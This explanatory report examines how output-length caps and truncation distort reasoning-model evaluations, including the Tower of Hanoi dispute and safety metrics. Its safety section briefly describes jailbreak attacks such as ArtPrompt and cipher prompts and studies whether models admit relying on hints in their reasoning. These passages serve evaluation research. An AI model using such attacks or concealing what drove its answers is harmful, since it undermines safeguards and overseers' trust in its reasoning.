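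This explanation and looping can overlap. An output with no answer can't match the most common answer, so it would probably count as scatter. Some of the scatter among long outputs may therefore come from unfinished outputs rather than from reasoning that went wrong.

### How many truncated outputs are loops

In at least one coding study, most truncated runs were real breakdowns. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, tested nine open reasoning models on three sets of programming problems with a cap of 16,384 tokens. They classified 2,848 of the 3,298 outputs that reached the cap, or 86.4%, as loops.

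About nine-tenths of the truncated outputs came from LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three sets, where two of the models left more than half of their outputs unfinished. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models loop when the next step of a solution is hard to find and repetition is easier to predict. If so, loops should be concentrated on hard questions, as slow but useful reasoning is. An evaluator who finds most of the truncation on hard questions therefore can't tell from that alone whether the models are looping or reasoning usefully.

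Their detector flags an output if any 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, occurs in it at least 20 times. When they read the truncated outputs it had not flagged, they found more repetition that fell below this threshold, so they treat 86.4% as a lower bound.

The figure is a lower bound on how many outputs repeat themselves, but not necessarily on how many would never finish. Twenty separate copies of a 30-unit passage take up only 600 units, a small part of a 16,384-token output. A model that rewrites the same few lines of code while testing different ideas could meet the criterion and still be making progress. The compression test in *Demystifying OPD* avoids some of these false alarms because it examines only the end of the output, where a stuck model should still be repeating itself, but it can miss loops made of long passages. Neither test can show that an output would have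 continued forever. Checking that would require running some of the flagged outputs further.

Sampling settings also affect how often a model loops. Loops are especially common under greedy decoding and at low temperature, which keeps the model close to its most probable tokens. More randomness gives a looping model more chances to escape, although Huang and colleagues say it doesn't fix the underlying weakness. An evaluator who switches to greedy decoding between two checkpoints could therefore raise the truncation rate without any change in the model.

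Training can reduce loops where a larger cap would not. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on its own short, correct outputs, after removing any that looped. They report up to 96.8% fewer loops and chains of thought 34.6% shorter on average, with the same or better accuracy.

### What a larger cap would do

When reasoning is slow but useful, raising the cap lets more outputs finish, so the truncation rate falls and the score rises, as happened in the cap sweeps.

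Raising the cap normally only makes a looping output longer. A few outputs may stop looping by chance under random sampling, but most will reach the larger cap too, using more tokens. If the model gave its answer before the loop began, a better extractor could recover the credit without extra tokens.

A model that no longer produces its stop token keeps writing after it has finished the problem, so a larger cap lets it write more redundant text. If a model instead ends its output before closing its reasoning, it never reaches the cap, so raising the cap changes nothing. The truncation rate excludes these early stops unless the evaluator counts every missing answer as truncation.

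One evaluation can contain all of these failures. Suppose that, of 100 outputs, 55 finish, 15 are still reasoning usefully when they reach the cap, 20 are looping and 10 stop early without an answer. The truncation rate is 35%. If doubling the cap lets 12 of the slow outputs finish and 9 of those are correct, the score rises by 9 points and truncation falls to 23%. With further doublings, at most three more outputs can finish, so truncation levels off near 20%. The 10 early stops remain wrong at every cap.

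## The dispute over sudden failure on larger puzzles

Outputs can also grow because larger puzzles need longer lists of moves, so a plot of accuracy against puzzle size can show a cliff where the answers no longer fit under the cap. In 2025, researchers argued over whether this explained a widely reported result from Apple, and the evidence suggests that it mostly did not.

### What the Apple study measured

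In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Checker Jumping swaps two rows of checkers, and Blocks World rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present.

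The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers sampled 25 outputs per puzzle size and replayed each list of moves in a simulator, which rejected the whole solution if any move broke the rules.

On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved puzzles with five disks (31 moves) almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was near zero on larger puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may fail at different sizes.

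The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as accuracy approached zero. This decline was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. The cap is unlikely to explain the decline, because outputs that kept reaching a 64,000-token limit would have stayed at about that length. Shojaee and colleagues report that the models mostly stayed well below their limits.

However, they don't give a truncation rate for each puzzle size, and they analysed only outputs that followed the requested format. This filter may have removed some truncated outputs, since the simulator can't check an output that stops before its list of moves. The number of outputs behind each accuracy figure evidently varied, because two of the figures they quote for DeepSeek-R1, 18.2% and 44.1%, are impossible with exactly 25 samples.

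### The comment and its correction

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the collapse mainly on the design of the experiments, including the limit on output length. The first version of this comment assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again after each new move. With M moves and 10 tokens per move, that takes

10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens.

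The total is 20,160 tokens for six disks and 81,280 for seven. A 64,000-token budget would therefore run out at seven disks, close to where accuracy began to fall, so the cap looked like a good explanation for the drop.

The assumption came from the prompt, which told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. Readers pointed out that on larger puzzles the models actually skip this and go straight to the final list. Lawsen accepted the objection and replaced the formula. (The first version also claimed to use 5 tokens per move, while its formulas used 10.) If a model writes only the final list, the number of tokens is about

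10(2^N − 1) + C,

where C is a constant for setup and formatting. The table leaves out C.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

On this estimate, a complete answer exceeds the budget only at 13 disks or more. Lawsen acknowledges in the corrected version that most models had failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper because of concern about output limits.

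The estimate of 10 tokens per move comes from OpenAI's tokenizer, and other companies' models split text differently. That difference is too small to make the cap a plausible explanation at eight disks, where each move would have to take about 250 tokens for the list to fill the budget.

Reasoning also uses tokens, which matters more on the largest puzzles. At 12 disks, the final list of moves leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning, so a model that also wrote out the full list once while reasoning would run out. At eight disks, the budget has room for 25 copies of the list. The cap may therefore have affected some outputs at 12 disks, but it is unlikely to have caused the collapse at eight.

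The position of the first wrong move gives more direct evidence. The models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten. At 10 tokens per move, those mistakes come roughly 500 and 1,000 tokens into the list. A cap cuts off the end of a list, so it can't cause these earlier errors.

### Do models shorten their answers by choice?

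Lawsen's corrected version keeps the original conclusion but changes the proposed explanation. Lawsen now claims that models stop early by themselves when they predict a very long answer, perhaps because they misjudge how much output they can produce. The evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

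This explanation differs from truncation, because raising the cap probably wouldn't lengthen such an output unless the model was told about the change. But if the claim is right, the low scores still understate what the models can do.

The claim is testable, because a model that abbreviates should leave a correct but incomplete list, which the simulator can distinguish from a list with an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues recorded early mistakes, which suggests that typical failures involved wrong moves. But they don't report how many failed lists were merely incomplete, and their format filter may have removed outputs that described the pattern instead of listing moves. The Twitter example shows that models sometimes abbreviate, but not how often. Counting the correct but incomplete lists would help, as would repeating the test with a prompt stating that the full list will fit.

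Abbreviation does not explain the failures on shorter puzzles well. River Crossing with three pairs of people needs only 11 moves, and the models made mistakes as early as move four. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour needs 24 moves, and accuracy collapsed there too. Lawsen argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out while other puzzles require a search. That is a fair criticism of comparisons between puzzles, but it also means that something other than length must explain the failures on short puzzles.

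Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, while the printed list would take about 330,000. Lawsen says there were too few trials for a strong statistical result, but it's plausible that these models know the method, which is a textbook example of recursion.

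Knowing the method doesn't guarantee that a model can carry it out for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found the same with Checker Jumping, whose algorithm the models are less likely to have memorized. Both sides' results are consistent with the models knowing the method but making mistakes as they carry it out.

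### How small errors can produce a cliff without a cap

A solution counts only if every move is legal and the last one completes the puzzle, and the number of moves doubles with each added disk. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of getting each move wrong, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never recovers from a mistake. It would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten. Accuracy falls steeply even though the model is equally reliable on every move and no output reaches a cap. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same effect for other all-or-nothing metrics.

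Lawsen gives a similar calculation for tokens but doesn't accept it as proof of a fundamental limit. He argues that models can recognize their limitations and adapt, for example by writing a program. That is a reasonable objection to a claim about what models can ever do, but the arithmetic still applies when the evaluator requires a full list.

Shojaee and colleagues tested the related idea that the randomness of sampling causes the mistakes. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding (temperature zero). It collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with ordinary sampling, so random sampling is not the main cause. The test doesn't rule out accumulating errors as a cause, because even the most probable token can be part of a wrong move.

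A constant error rate probably isn't the whole explanation either. If "almost every time" means that Claude solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, the same error rate per move would give about 66% accuracy at eight disks, but the measured accuracy was near zero. Errors per move must have become more common as the puzzles grew. Claude also sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which neither a fixed cap nor a fixed error rate predicts.

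### Splitting the puzzle into short outputs

If a limit on output length caused the collapse, models should do much better when they can solve the puzzle over many short outputs. Several follow-up experiments tested this.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten disks. Success still fell as the number of disks rose, and the model had serious trouble with about eight or more. On those larger puzzles it often failed early, when it had written little.

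This is strong evidence that the cap isn't the only cause. It also weakens the claim about abbreviation, since the model had no long list to avoid. But it doesn't measure how much the shorter outputs helped, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues changed the model as well as the method. They compared Gemini with results for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 that they estimated from the Apple study's plots. Errors could also still accumulate, because one bad stage spoiled the rest of the attempt.

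They then had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This worked worse, with trouble starting at four disks, which takes only 15 moves. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing, so a larger cap on each output wouldn't have helped.

The same researchers retested River Crossing, where the Apple study had a more serious flaw. The study's original version included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and scored the models' answers to them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted that analysis to fewer than six pairs, and point out that most models failed from three pairs onwards. Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for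 three, though those solutions are far shorter. Gemini could therefore write a long list of correct moves when each move was easy to find.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) check for truncation most directly in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, with and without reasoning, for a full solution in one output, capped at 30,000 tokens, for puzzles with up to eight disks. Accuracy collapsed even though no output reached the cap.

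Su and colleagues repeat a version of Lawsen's original formula, but their results contradict it. The formula predicts about 325,000 tokens for eight disks, more than ten times their cap, yet no output reached the cap. The corrected formula gives 2,550 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning. They stopped at eight disks, so their results don't cover the sizes at which a 64,000-token cap would matter.

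Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 also attempted the Tower of Hanoi interactively, moving one disk at a time by calling a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. They did not have to track the disks or write a long answer. They still failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, usually because they returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. Each model ran only once in each setting, so the exact sizes at which they failed are uncertain.

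The best result came from a system that split the work much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. The system made all 1,048,575 moves in the solution correctly. Writing those moves in a single output would take more than 10 million tokens.

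Each prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned only the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled several answers for each step and accepted one when it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and sampled again.

Voting made an enormous difference. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, the correct answer wins a vote with a lead of k with probability

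1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If the model gets a step right 99.9% of the time and a move needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. The chance of any mistake over the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would make roughly a thousand mistakes. The calculation assumes that errors on repeated attempts at a step are independent. They weren't entirely independent, but discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the model repeatedly went wrong.

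Meyerson and colleagues found that adding disks barely changed the error rate per move. A move in a larger puzzle is therefore not much harder for a model that sees only the current position and a clear strategy. Failures in a single long output probably come from making so many moves without correction, and perhaps also from the growing amount of text the model has to keep track of.

The system's results do not show that a cap caused the models in the Apple study to fail. The system removed the need for a long output, but it also supplied the strategy, started each call afresh and corrected errors by voting. Its own 750-token limit helped, because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and the system replaced the long answers instead of scoring them as failures.

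### Binary addition, where truncation did change the curve

GPT-5's binary addition results, mentioned earlier, are one example of a measured effect of the cap as questions grow. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, the model added pairs of 8- to 128-bit numbers at a medium reasoning level. The test covered eight sizes and four input formats, with 128 problems per size. An answer counted only if every bit of the sum was right.

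Between 3% and 25% of outputs ran out of tokens, depending on the format. Accuracy dipped at intermediate sizes, where truncation was most common, then recovered at larger ones. That pattern is a warning sign that truncation may have caused the dip, because a model that was losing the ability to add longer numbers would be unlikely to improve again as the numbers grew.

The gain of up to 0.58 from excluding truncated outputs also shows that truncation was concentrated at certain puzzle sizes. At each size, the gain equals the truncation rate multiplied by the accuracy of finished outputs, so a gain of 0.58 means that at least 58% of outputs at that size must have been truncated. An overall truncation rate of 25% or less can therefore include a much higher rate at one size.

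It is less clear why responses to the longest sums weren't truncated most often. GPT-5 may have reasoned less on problems it found too hard, as the models tested on puzzles did beyond a certain puzzle size. This is only a guess, because the study doesn't report the length of GPT-5's reasoning at each size.

Excluding the truncated outputs didn't change the study's overall grade for any task. The study graded a task easy if the model reached 90% accuracy on the largest size, 128 bits, and hard otherwise. Someone using the same data to find the size at which GPT-5 starts to fail could still get the wrong answer, because that depends on the results at intermediate sizes.

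## When the measured quantity is a behaviour

Safety evaluations often report how frequently a model does something, such as refusing a request, rather than how often it is right. A generation cap can raise or lower this rate, depending on where in the output the behaviour usually appears and how the grader treats unfinished text.

### Where the behaviour appears

A reasoning model normally states a refusal in its final answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, label only the final answers of four open reasoning models as refusals or compliance. Under this rule, an output that stops mid-reasoning has no final answer to label, even if the model had already written in its chain of thought that it should decline.

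Harmful compliance also appears mostly in the answer, but a grader may recognise it from the answer's first paragraph, and a model sometimes drafts the harmful text while reasoning. A model can acknowledge using a hint, or correct itself, anywhere in its chain of thought.

A missing answer can be a refusal. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of programming tasks, reports nine empty results from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, six of which were safety refusals.

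### Three ways to grade the same outputs

Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests and refuses the rest, both early and late in training. Early on, every output finishes and the evaluator measures 20%. Later the outputs are longer, and 600 out of 1,000 reach the cap before the answer.

We assume that truncation is unrelated to whether the model would comply, so 80 of the finished outputs comply and 120 of the truncated ones would have. We also assume that the grader judges finished outputs correctly. It marks 270 truncated outputs as harmful: the 120 that would have complied, and 150 that discuss the request in detail but would have ended in a refusal.

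| Treatment of truncated outputs | Marked harmful | Outputs counted | Measured rate | Apparent change from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as negative | 80 | 1,000 | 8% | fall |
| Exclude | 80 | 400 | 20% | none |
| Grade the partial text | 350 | 1,000 | 35% | rise |

The model's tendency to comply did not change, and all three rates come from the same outputs. An evaluator who counts truncated outputs as negative would conclude that training made the model much safer, while one who grades the partial text would conclude the opposite.

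The rise in the last row depends on the grader's mistakes. The measured rate would stay at 20% if the grader marked 120 of the 600 fragments as harmful, and would fall if it marked fewer.

Exclusion gives the right answer here only because truncation was unrelated to the behaviour. If the model reasons longer before complying than before refusing, 160 of the 200 harmful outputs might reach the cap. Only 40 of the 400 finished outputs would then be harmful, so the measured rate would be 10%. If it reasons longer before refusing, perhaps only 40 harmful outputs would reach the cap, and the measured rate would be 40%.

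The result also depends on whether the evaluator measures refusal or compliance. In the original example, the model would refuse 80% of requests, but only 320 of the 1,000 outputs contain a finished refusal. An evaluator who counts truncated outputs as negative for both behaviours gets 32% refusal and 8% harmful compliance. If the evaluator then counts every output that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, the attack success rate is 68%.

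*LatentMD* (2026), which measures formatting errors rather than safety, excludes every output that reached its cap of 7,168 tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost no outputs this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 12%, and another model lost 19.2%. The paper acknowledges that a loss of that size weakens comparisons between models. Some of Gemini's truncated outputs were repetition loops, so the exclusion also removed a different kind of failure.

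### Attack success and the number of tokens

The clearest direct evidence comes from tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of generated tokens could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. The effect appeared with a crude grader, taken from earlier work, that searches the output for set phrases. Earlier papers had used different token limits, so Mazeika and colleagues considered the success rates in those papers essentially impossible to compare.

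Graders of this kind typically look for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if they find none. Because Mazeika and colleagues used greedy decoding, a larger cap should only add text to the end of an output. The added text may contain a refusal phrase, so the measured success rate should fall or stay the same. With a very small cap, a model that restates the request before declining counts as jailbroken.

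They standardised the cap at 512 tokens, which was enough for the metric to settle, and trained a classifier to replace phrase matching. The classifier counts an attack as successful if the model clearly attempted the requested task, so a keylogger script with faulty code still counts. A harmful answer cut off halfway can also count, which makes the result less sensitive to the cap.

A limit of 512 tokens suited the chat models of 2024, but it is probably too small for many reasoning models, since it cut off most of Qwen3-8B's thinking-mode outputs on school mathematics. A model may need less reasoning to refuse a request than to solve a word problem, but an evaluator who kept the old limit could still be grading many unfinished chains of thought.

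Phrase matching is still used. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Fourteen used phrase matching, 39 used classifiers and 35 used language models as judges, and some combined methods. The review recommends that researchers report the judge's prompt, the model version and the score threshold, but its recommendations don't mention the generation cap.

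Wan and colleagues also applied eight graders to the same 1,040 outputs and got attack success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. One grader, OpenAI's moderation classifier, flagged 34 of Llama-3's outputs that the human annotator had not counted as successful attacks. Phrase matching identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier receives only the response, not the request, so it can flag a refusal that names the weapon. It could well make the same mistake on a truncated chain of thought, which often restates the request and contains no refusal yet. Wan and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, and their human labels come from a single annotator.

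### DeepSeek-R1 under three caps

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, made DeepSeek-R1 begin each output with reasoning and ran it on adversarial prompts with output caps of 256, 512 and about 8,000 tokens. A judge model built by their company, HydroX AI, scored each output from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

Shorter outputs generally received lower safety scores, but the effect of length depended on the attack. Scores rose with length for ArtPrompt, an attack that hides a forbidden word in a picture made of text characters. They fell beyond 512 tokens for attacks that encode the request in a cipher or mix languages. Li and colleagues suggest that longer outputs sometimes let the model correct itself and sometimes expose it to the attack for longer.

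Truncation could produce both patterns without any change in how the model reasons. Under a 256-token cap, the judge probably often saw unfinished reasoning. If the model was going to refuse, the refusal would appear only under the larger cap, and the safety score would rise. If the model had to decode a cipher before it could comply, the harmful content would also appear only under the larger cap, and the score would fall. Li and colleagues don't report truncation rates, so readers can't tell from the results whether truncation or the paper's own explanation accounts for these patterns.

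They also found that reasoning made up a smaller share of the output as the cap grew, and concluded that the model shifts from structured reasoning to direct answers. But raising the cap can lower that share even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a model always writes 600 tokens of reasoning followed by 400 tokens of answer. Under caps of 256 and 512, the whole recorded output is reasoning. Under a cap of 8,000, reasoning makes up 60% of the output.

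### When the reasoning is really shorter

A model that reasons briefly and then answers differs from one whose reasoning the engine cut off. Ri and colleagues help separate these cases, because every output they graded had an answer. They shortened chains of thought to between 20% and 80% of their natural length, sampled eight final answers from each shortened chain, and checked whether those answers agreed on refusing or complying.

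They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight answers that refuse. This is 0 if all eight agree, 0.44 if one dissents, and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 even when only 20% of the reasoning remained, so all eight answers must have agreed for most of the shortened chains.

This measure captures only how well answers from the same shortened chain agree with one another, so the full chain could still have led to a different verdict. However, a comparison with thinking switched off supports the same conclusion. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority verdict, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Thinking made three of the models more likely to comply and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

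In these models, losing some reasoning therefore changes a minority of decisions, but if the answer is cut off, the graded text contains no decision. When a measured refusal rate falls sharply under a small cap, missing answers are a more likely cause than lost reasoning. The tests covered four open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and larger models may depend more on their reasoning.

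Training a model to write less can have effects of its own. Two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems with a reward that favours shorter correct answers:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z)).

Here accuracy is 1 or 0, α sets the strength of the penalty, z is how many standard deviations longer the output is than the average correct output in its group, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α at 0.4, a correct output of average length scores 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter scores 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.71.

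They then gave the models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to one option. Among the outputs that switched to the hinted option, they measured the share whose chain of thought included a statement that the answer depended on the hint. This share was higher for the models trained to write less, and it rose roughly in line with how much the penalty had shortened the models' reasoning on a separate mathematics test.

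Part of this increase could be selection by length, since the original model's admission rate also varied with output length. To check, the researchers calculated the rate the original Qwen model would have had if its outputs had been as short as those of the most heavily penalised version. The difference in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. Penalised models also admitted using the hint more often than the original at the same output length, so the model itself had changed, though the researchers couldn't find out how.

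A generation cap would affect this measure differently. An output cut off before its answer can't count as having switched to the hint, so the measure excludes truncated outputs. A small cap would leave only the shorter outputs, which could raise or lower the admission rate without any training.

The grading rule also matters when nothing reaches the cap. Earlier researchers reported that length penalties make models less open about hints, but they counted any mention of certain keywords as openness. When the two researchers graded some of the same models by whether the reasoning included a statement that the model relied on the hint, openness increased. Both models they trained themselves are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

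The penalty also changed how models refused. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, terse refusals became more common and refusals with explanations less common, while the overall refusal rate changed little. A terse refusal is more likely than an explained one to finish within a small cap, so an evaluator using such a cap could record a rise in refusals when the models had mostly become briefer.

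### The sudden rise in "wait"

A well-known jump in a behaviour occurred during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Guo and colleagues describe a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" as an "aha moment" that "marks a distinct change in reasoning patterns". According to the supplement to their paper, the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

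Guo and colleagues report that the training cap doubled at step 8,200 and that the spikes appeared "after step 8000", but they do not connect the two. The idea that the larger cap contributed to the spikes is therefore only an inference from the timing. The phrase "after step 8000" does not show whether the spikes began before or after the cap changed, and if they began before, the larger cap cannot have started them.

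The supplement also tracks ten reflective words together, including "wait", "but", "however" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. Guo and colleagues call it a frequency but don't say whether they counted per output, per token or over a whole batch. The vertical axes run to 14,000 for all ten words and 1,400 for "wait". These numbers are too large to be a share of tokens, and 14,000 is implausibly high for an average output. One guess is that they are totals for the 512 outputs in a training step, which would put the tops of the axes at about 27 reflective words and 2.7 uses of "wait" per output.

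If the counts are totals, longer outputs would raise them even if the model reflected no more often per thousand tokens. This is a serious problem for the ten-word count, because "but" and "however" are common in any long text. It is less of a problem for the "wait" result, because a word that is nearly absent stays rare when outputs become a few times longer. The model must therefore have started using "wait" more often in at least part of its outputs.

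As with the jump in accuracy at the same step, the larger cap could have revealed text that the old one cut off, or changed what the model learned. The extra text alone would cause a spike only if "wait" were common late in the longest outputs and rare elsewhere. If rewards for very long outputs reinforced the habit of stopping to reconsider, the change in reasoning would be real, even though the cap triggered it.

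Counting "wait" per thousand tokens in only the first few thousand tokens of each output would help. Neither cap directly affects that part of the text, so a jump there would mean the model's writing had changed.

### Safety evaluations that count truncated outputs

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, report truncation and check whether it affects their results. They tested eight models on 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious illness plans to treat it without a doctor and asks for advice on medication. They capped each response at 2,000 tokens wherever the provider allowed a cap. They graded truncated responses on the partial text, then repeated the analysis without those responses.

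Four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1,500 responses reached the cap. Its conversations contained unsafe advice 97.2% of the time with or without those four responses, and 97.4% of the time when the four conversations containing them were excluded. Truncation was therefore too rare to explain the result. But Jamil and Schmitt switched off reasoning modes where they could, so their study offers little evidence about long chains of thought.

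A short search of preprints submitted since June 2025 found no other safety evaluation that counts truncated outputs. There may well be others, since the search did not cover company system cards, news or the wider web. On this evidence, the claim that caps distort behaviour rates is less well tested than the claim that they distort accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues demonstrated a large effect but used a crude grader, and Li and colleagues varied the cap without reporting truncation. Neither experiment is as informative as Verma's accuracy sweep, which recorded the truncation rate at every cap.

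## How to report caps and test whether a cliff is real

An evaluator can usually tell an apparent cliff from a real decline, but this takes information that many published results leave out.

### What published evaluations state about their limits

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* lists the settings that developers used to test 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024. Seventeen models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, two had 3,000 and one had 3,072. The paper's table gives no limit for the remaining model.

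The three models with short limits were all built on Qwen2.5-Math, which the same study tests with at most 4,096 tokens, so their developers were probably working within what the base model could process. Scores at 3,000 and 32,768 tokens still come from different tests. When the researchers lowered the limit for three models on three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell, especially on problems with long solutions, and the size of the fall varied by model and benchmark. The table of settings doesn't show how many outputs each limit cut off.

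McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, collected typical token budgets for harder benchmarks and tested six models with larger budgets. Most of the team, including the lead author, work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
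| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million, estimated | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million, estimated | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

These budgets cover a whole run, including the text the model reads, so they are not generation caps. Each call to the model had a separate limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens. The published limit for TerminalBench was on time and the one for SWE-Bench Pro was on turns, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated the equivalents in tokens from their own runs. Their paper describes the 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam as total tokens in one place and output tokens in another.

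The gains also come partly from extra attempts, not just from letting models finish. A larger budget allowed more attempts, and a run counted as solved if any of its submitted answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the models got no feedback on their answers, the larger budget added 8.3 points, and attempts after the first added 9.3. Extra attempts may therefore explain most of that gain.

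NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, a guide to the company's testing tool, recommends raising the token limit considerably for reasoning models. The tool counts how many outputs start reasoning and how many finish. In the guide's example, all 2,860 outputs that started reasoning also finished. According to the guide, this suggests that the limit was high enough.

The count of responses with unfinished reasoning is a useful warning, but it can miss an answer that the cap cut off after the reasoning had closed. It can also overstate the cap's effect, because it includes responses where the model stopped by itself in the middle of its reasoning, which can happen at any cap.

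### The minimum report

Verma recommends publishing four things with every accuracy figure:

1. the cap
2. the distribution of actual output lengths, preferably with the median and high percentiles
3. the truncation rate
4. the conditions under which the engine stops.

For a training run, the evaluator should report these for every checkpoint, along with the rule for grading truncated outputs.

At step 3,000 of the constructed example, the report would give a cap of 32,768 tokens, a median length of 32,000, a 90th percentile at the cap and a truncation rate of 48%. It would also include the stopping rule (the end-of-sequence token or the cap) and the score for truncated outputs (zero). The 90th percentile of natural length is about 53,000 tokens, but the evaluator can't measure it because every truncated output has a recorded length of 32,768. With 48% of outputs truncated, only the percentiles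 below the 52nd are natural lengths.

Reports also need to give a separate truncation rate for each benchmark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* recommends this after finding that its cap was ample for MATH-500 but only adequate for AIME. Pooling the benchmarks can hide such a difference. If 0.5% of outputs are truncated on a set of 500 questions and 10% on a set of 30, the pooled rate is about 1%.

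Verma suggests choosing a cap by raising it on a small set of separate questions until truncation is near zero and the score is within a chosen tolerance of its plateau. The evaluator then confirms the choice on other questions. Verma would repeat this whenever the model, prompt, task or reasoning mode changes. A later checkpoint is a changed model, so evaluators need to recheck a cap chosen at the start of training as outputs grow.

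### Testing a suspicious drop

The test starts with a record of why each output stopped. *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's earlier book on reinforcement learning, says that checking for truncation takes three lines of code and belongs in every evaluation script. Many inference engines return a `finish_reason` field, which reads "length" when the output reached the limit and "stop" when the model ended the output itself. An output marked "stop" can still lack an answer, so the evaluator should count such outputs separately.

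A provider may cut off outputs at its own limit rather than the one the evaluator set. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal document tasks, reports that MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions, considers switching providers and running the model again if frequent truncation suggests such a limit. The study also separates outputs that used all 32,768 tokens from requests that returned nothing, because a failed request is not evidence about the model's reasoning.

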